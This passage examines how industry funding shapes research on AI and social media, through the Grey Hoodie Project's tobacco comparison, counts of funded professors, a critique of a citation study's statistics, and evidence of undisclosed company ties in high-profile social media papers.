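In September, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, wrote about the fund in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026). She asked in the subtitle what Anthropic's $200 million would cost "the funding-starved social sciences". In July, she and Craig Callender of the University of California, San Diego, had set out a general account of how industry influences research.

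*Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) argues that a company can shape research without corrupting any study, by funding the areas whose findings suit it. A social media company, for example, might fund work on how users spread misinformation but not on its platform's role. Even if every resulting paper were accurate, the public would hear much more about users than about platforms.

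The same could happen with Anthropic's fund. If it pays for ten excellent trials of retraining, governments will know a lot about retraining and perhaps very little about slower adoption. How much harm this does depends on what the economists would have studied otherwise. Farrell noted that the Trump administration was eliminating National Science Foundation funding for economics, political science and sociology, so some of them may be unable to run a large study without the fund. That is a strong reason to take the money, but it also makes the recipients more dependent on the company.

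O'Connor and Callender's open letter asked philosophy journals to require authors to disclose industry ties and conflicts of interest. It had about 170 signatures when they published their article. O'Connor told *Science* that ties between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). In the discussion under O'Connor and Callender's article, the philosopher Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, welcomed disclosure but asked whether bans on industry-funded papers would follow. Callender answered that the letter called only for transparency.

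Patrick Lin signed the letter but worried that reporting every paid conference trip would be a burden. He also asked why journals should single out industry when religious and political commitments can bias people too. O'Connor replied that companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product, and that this makes their influence more systematic than that of a scholar's private beliefs.

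Victor Kumar accepted that funding should be disclosed but argued that most work on AI ethics is already critical of AI, and that professional and social pressures distort the field more than company money does. Callender replied that a small amount of biased work can have a large effect once lobbyists and legislators use it, as happened with tobacco. Both could be right, since Kumar was describing the balance of opinion in the journals and Callender was describing how the work is used outside them.

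Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, also conceded that philosophers with industry ties may neglect important questions or treat strong objections too briefly, and that readers can't see these choices on the page. Disclosure would help with the second problem, because readers who know about the tie can check whether a paper treats objections too briefly. It would do much less about neglected questions, because a study that nobody proposed never becomes a paper that could include a disclosure.

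Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), a November opinion piece by student columnist Amelia Zai, is more about what university research helps companies build than about biased findings. Zai pointed to a $125 million semiconductor hub that the engineering school at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) launched with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies, and to computer science labs that work with Amazon and Coco Robotics. She wrote after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over self-improving AI models. She argued that competition makes it easy for companies to disregard such warnings, and that researchers who work with these companies must consider the consequences.

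Zai did not ask UCLA to end the partnerships, and she gave no example of a company changing a UCLA study. She also moves quickly from AI companies in general to particular labs, although a group working on delivery robots may have little to do with self-improving models. Lucy Avetisyan, co-chair of the UCLA AI Committee, told the newspaper that the field needs people "who can both build these systems and question them." Zai would probably agree, but neither says who will fund that questioning when AI companies are funding the development of the systems.

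## The Grey Hoodie Project and later measurements of company influence

Critics of company funding cannot count the studies that researchers never proposed, so they have counted grants, employers, citations and topics instead. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) made the best-known version of the argument in AI. It compared technology companies with tobacco companies and argued that both industries funded universities in order to influence research and public debate. Mohamed Abdalla was studying machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. They settled their list of 14 Big Tech companies by discussion and a vote among outsiders. The list includes IBM and Samsung, a corporate member of the MIT-IBM lab.

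### The tobacco comparison

In 1954, American tobacco companies were losing customers after press reports linked smoking to lung cancer. They placed a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with health experts, and created a body to pay for independent research. By 1986 this body, the Council for Tobacco Research, boasted of spending over $130 million and supporting nearly 2,600 papers. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive, and looked for research that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

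The brothers concluded from this history that an industry under attack funds universities for four reasons: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions, to influence the questions scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics it can use.

On public image, the brothers noted that the defense in a 1990 trial showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools the council supported. They compared this with the Partnership on AI, which IBM, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon founded in 2016 to develop good practices for AI. Some nonprofit participants complained that they had no power in the partnership. Its director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat in 2020 that changing the behavior of large companies takes time.

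The evidence that companies influence university events is stronger for tobacco than for technology. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at Toronto after law students helped bring criminal charges against a retailer that had sold tobacco to a minor. For technology companies, the brothers mainly showed that the companies were present. At least two were top-level sponsors of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, every year from 2015, and almost all its ethics workshops had an organizer with company ties. This gives the companies a chance to influence a program, but doesn't show that any of them did.

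"The Grey Hoodie Project" takes its name from Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco company Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. The grey hoodie stands for technical academics. The paper also cites a closer parallel from the technology industry, a former Google policy employee's account of deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

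Their argument about research questions matters most for a lab like MIT-IBM's, and it doesn't depend on companies deliberately steering research. Professors need grants, so they learn what funders like and adjust their proposals. Suppose one professor proposes a way to equalize the error rates of hiring software for men and women, and another wants to study whether employers should use such software at all. A company reviewer may sincerely think the first proposal is better science. After ten years of such decisions, the first professor has trained many students, while the second has moved to another subject. The MIT-IBM lab's two-investigator rule can filter questions in a similar way.

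The computer scientist Rediet Abebe said at NeurIPS in 2020 that one person might keep a funder's wishes out of their work, but if many researchers take money from the same source, "there's going to be a communal shift" toward work that serves the funder.

Abdalla and Abdalla called their analogy between Big Tech and Big Tobacco polarizing and imperfect, because people largely regard Big Tech as having benefited society and it is much harder to trace harm to an algorithm than to trace a death to smoking. They also acknowledged that the four universities they studied are all elite, so their results may not hold elsewhere, and that they had no internal records comparable to the ones that lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release.

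That last limit is serious, since the tobacco case is convincing largely because the documents show lawyers rejecting research for what it might find. The brothers had a leaked Google instruction to "strike a positive tone", but Google gave it to its own scientists, and the brothers could only suggest that grants to professors might go through similar checks. They also admitted choosing tobacco partly to provoke a gut reaction, since early readers couldn't see how funding might sway research. The comparison may get people to think about the problem, but it may also make weak evidence look stronger. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reported that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial".

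The brothers did not want to ban company money. They considered it more acceptable for research on technical problems, but wanted people who study technology's effects on society to be financially independent. They suggested moving AI ethics research out of computer science departments and asked every researcher to post all funding and past affiliations online. They also proposed that universities state whether companies may fund individuals or only departments and national funding bodies. Mohamed Abdalla later proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, but he told Williams he was not optimistic, since whoever acted first would lose the money.

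### Counting professors with company money

To measure the reach of company money, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla listed research professors in computer science at MIT, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley, and checked their websites and CVs for any grant or award from a Big Tech company. They marked a professor's funding as unknown if there was too little information. They used the term "ethics authors" for professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

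The last column below gives the lowest and highest possible shares, which assume that none or all of the unknown professors had company money.

| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| AI professors | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| Ethics authors | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| All MIT professors | 22 | 14 | 30 | 61% | 33–79% |

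The brothers wrote that a majority of AI ethics faculty, 58%, were "looking to Big Tech for money". That figure covers only the 33 ethics authors whose funding they could determine. Among all 49, the share could be as low as 39%.

The table also provides no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers, since AI professors as a whole had the same 58% share. Companies that want better AI have a reason to fund AI professors, and many ethics authors are probably among them. The brothers warned that the companies' general interest in AI might explain the pattern.

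Under a wider definition that included past jobs and funding as a student, 32 of 33 ethics authors (97%) had a tie. Mohamed Abdalla, a former Google intern, would also count. The method probably inflates this figure, because a single mention of an internship is enough to show a tie, but ruling one out requires a fairly complete CV. Still, at least 65% of all 49 ethics authors had some tie.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*'s table of AI professors with any tie, the Stanford and Berkeley rows mistakenly repeat the rows for ethics authors. The printed figures for the four universities add up to 61 professors, but the printed total is 75. The total is probably right, because it fits the number of AI professors elsewhere in the paper. The error is still in the conference text, but it doesn't affect the main percentages.

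A bigger problem is that CVs seem to miss much of the money. The brothers found only three MIT computer scientists with IBM funding, although the MIT-IBM lab had made 83 awards in its first two years. Some of those awards went to other departments, and some professors may have won more than one, but three still looks far too low. Professors may not have listed joint projects as IBM grants.

Even a perfect count could not show that funding changed anyone's research. A small prize from Google 15 years ago counts the same as a grant that supports a professor's whole group today. Companies may also choose professors because they already work on questions the companies like. As with IBM's influence at MIT, a fairer test would compare professors' research before and after funding, ideally also comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed an award.

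The brothers also examined commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, and found that 10 of 17 had an author with past or present company ties. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, describe this result as 59% of such papers in "top AI journals", which makes the sample sound broader than 17 opinion pieces in two general science journals.

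### Funding and citations

Gnewuch and Ruas compiled a much larger dataset of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They classed a paper as industry-funded if its acknowledgments named a company as a funder. Although their paper's title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit, so small companies were included as well as Google.

The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Companies had begun to publish some important work only on their own websites or as preprints, which may explain part of the fall. The figures end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the share in 2026.

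Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funding. The gap has several possible causes. Companies may pick stronger researchers, or supply computers that make better results possible. They also release widely used tools, such as Meta's PyTorch, and researchers cite the papers that introduce them.

The statistics that the study builds on this gap are less reliable. It reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and concludes that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, or spread, in citation counts. For an ordinary correlation *r*, the share of variance explained is *r*²:

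0.133² ≈ 0.018

That is about 2%. The study reports the correlation as a result of Levene's test, but that test compares how much values vary within each group and doesn't produce a correlation.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. They seem to have calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. The industry-funded group had an h-index of 570 from 4,801 papers, and the group with other funding had 893 from 25,190.

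This calculation favors small groups. Ten papers with 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 citation have an h-index of 5, or 50% of the papers. Adding ten more papers with the same citation counts raises the index only to 7, or 35% of the papers, although the typical paper is cited as often as before. If the index grows roughly with the square root of a group's size, as it does in simple models, size alone would make the industry-funded group's share about 2.3 times that of the group with other funding. The actual ratio is about 3.4, so some of the advantage is probably real, but much of it comes from the method.

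The title also describes industry-funded work as having "greater insularity", meaning that industry-funded papers tend to cite one another. The study compares papers with industry funding, other funding and no funding. It measures insularity by taking the share of industry-funded papers' references that go to other industry-funded papers, then subtracting the average of that share across all three groups. If the shares were 15%, 12% and 12%, the average would be 13% and the score would be 2 percentage points. The actual score is also about 2 points, but the other two groups both scored higher for citing their own group, so industry-funded work is the least insular of the three by this measure.

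Industry-funded papers cite slightly more recent work than papers with other funding. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for the others, a difference of about seven weeks.

Measuring authorship gives much higher figures than measuring funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a company-affiliated author on 27.65% of papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, and on more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding on 11% of papers in this field between 2018 and 2022. An author count includes a company's own research but leaves out work by professors who received company gifts and had no company co-author.

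Neither measure counts a professor who takes no company money but builds on a company's models and data. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) concluded that it was increasingly infeasible to publish at the field's top conferences without using such models and data. This dependence would remain even if every university refused company grants.

### Hidden ties and neglected topics

The best recent evidence on which topics researchers study comes from research on social media, where some of the same companies fund studies of their own products. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's links to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. Cailin O'Connor, the philosopher who criticized Anthropic's fund, was a co-author.

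The study found that 49% of the papers had at least one author with a recent tie, but a reader could identify a tie from only 20% of the papers. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie the authors could have disclosed.

The definition of an industry tie is broad. If a biologist co-writes a paper with a Microsoft employee and two years later joins nine colleagues on a study of Twitter, that study counts as tied to industry even if Microsoft provided no funding. Past collaboration was the most common tie, so the 49% figure does not measure funding.

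But the search missed a lot of company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Studies that rely on acknowledgments, like the one by Gnewuch and Ruas, probably miss many grants too.

Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a company tie, but they included many of the field's leading researchers. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Researchers with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, which makes it hard for an editor to find an experienced reviewer without one. About a third of the academic editors had ties themselves.

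Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with some link to a company. The estimate is rough because they assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who gave their names.

To look for a bias in topics, the researchers grouped the papers by shared references, which produced five subjects. Company ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, political behavior and the analysis of social networks. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, which often tests how individuals respond to false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

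This finding closely matches O'Connor and Callender's example of a company that funds research on users but not on its platform's role. It is also better evidence than a count of funded professors, because it connects company ties to what people study. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them. Research on platforms may also attract people from physics and mathematics who need less help from companies. The study did not test whether funded papers reached conclusions more favorable to the companies.

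Other researchers can't easily check the classifications, because the authors withheld their data to protect the people in it. The authors did disclose their own links to companies. Two of them belong to a University of Washington center that has received money from Microsoft, and one was named on a 2018 Meta grant but received none of the money.

### The case for working with companies

The simplest defense of company funding is that it pays for more research. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* acknowledges that people who value research output may see it as purely positive, since the whole field benefits from more money and more demand for its skills. This is a reasonable response to the charge that funding harms science overall, but it doesn't address which subjects get the extra money.

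In 2017 a watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, published an analysis of academic papers with financial links to Google. Fortune (2017) reported that Google responded harshly and had told the *Wall Street Journal* that it did not pay any professors. Emails showed one professor asking Google for "$5,000, like last time" for work on a conference. But another, Daniel Crane, had declined Google's money for a paper opposing antitrust regulation of search engines, a position that suited the company. He evidently held that view without being paid for it, so agreement with a company doesn't prove influence.

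The strongest defense of company involvement is that some questions can't be answered without a company's data. For research on the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics who studied consenting users during the campaign. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that it had no authority to restrict the academics' findings. Abdalla and Abdalla had conceded that critical research is nearly impossible without access to company systems, though they wanted laws to require that access.

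Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer, later defended such work against an article by Krause and colleagues. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), they agreed that companies have too much power over data. But they strongly rejected the claims that industry partners had controlled how the research coded its variables and that the work was part of an effort to absolve the platforms of responsibility.

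The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers produce findings that others can't properly replicate. For example, if a study uses Meta's software to classify news sources as untrustworthy, an outside team needs that software to check the result, even if Meta promised not to censor the paper.

The critics also pointed to a temporary news algorithm that Meta used on Facebook. According to University College Dublin, a separate analysis found that the algorithm had cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. A Meta-funded study ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and overlapped substantially with the period when the algorithm was active, but the resulting paper did not make clear that the conditions were exceptional. Facebook returned to its earlier practice in March 2021.

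The episode is a more concrete example of company influence than any of the funding counts, because it affected what the researchers measured. Meta controlled the system they were studying, although they were free to publish whatever they found. Meta may have had good reasons to limit misinformation around an election, and the influence did not require anyone to intend to mislead.
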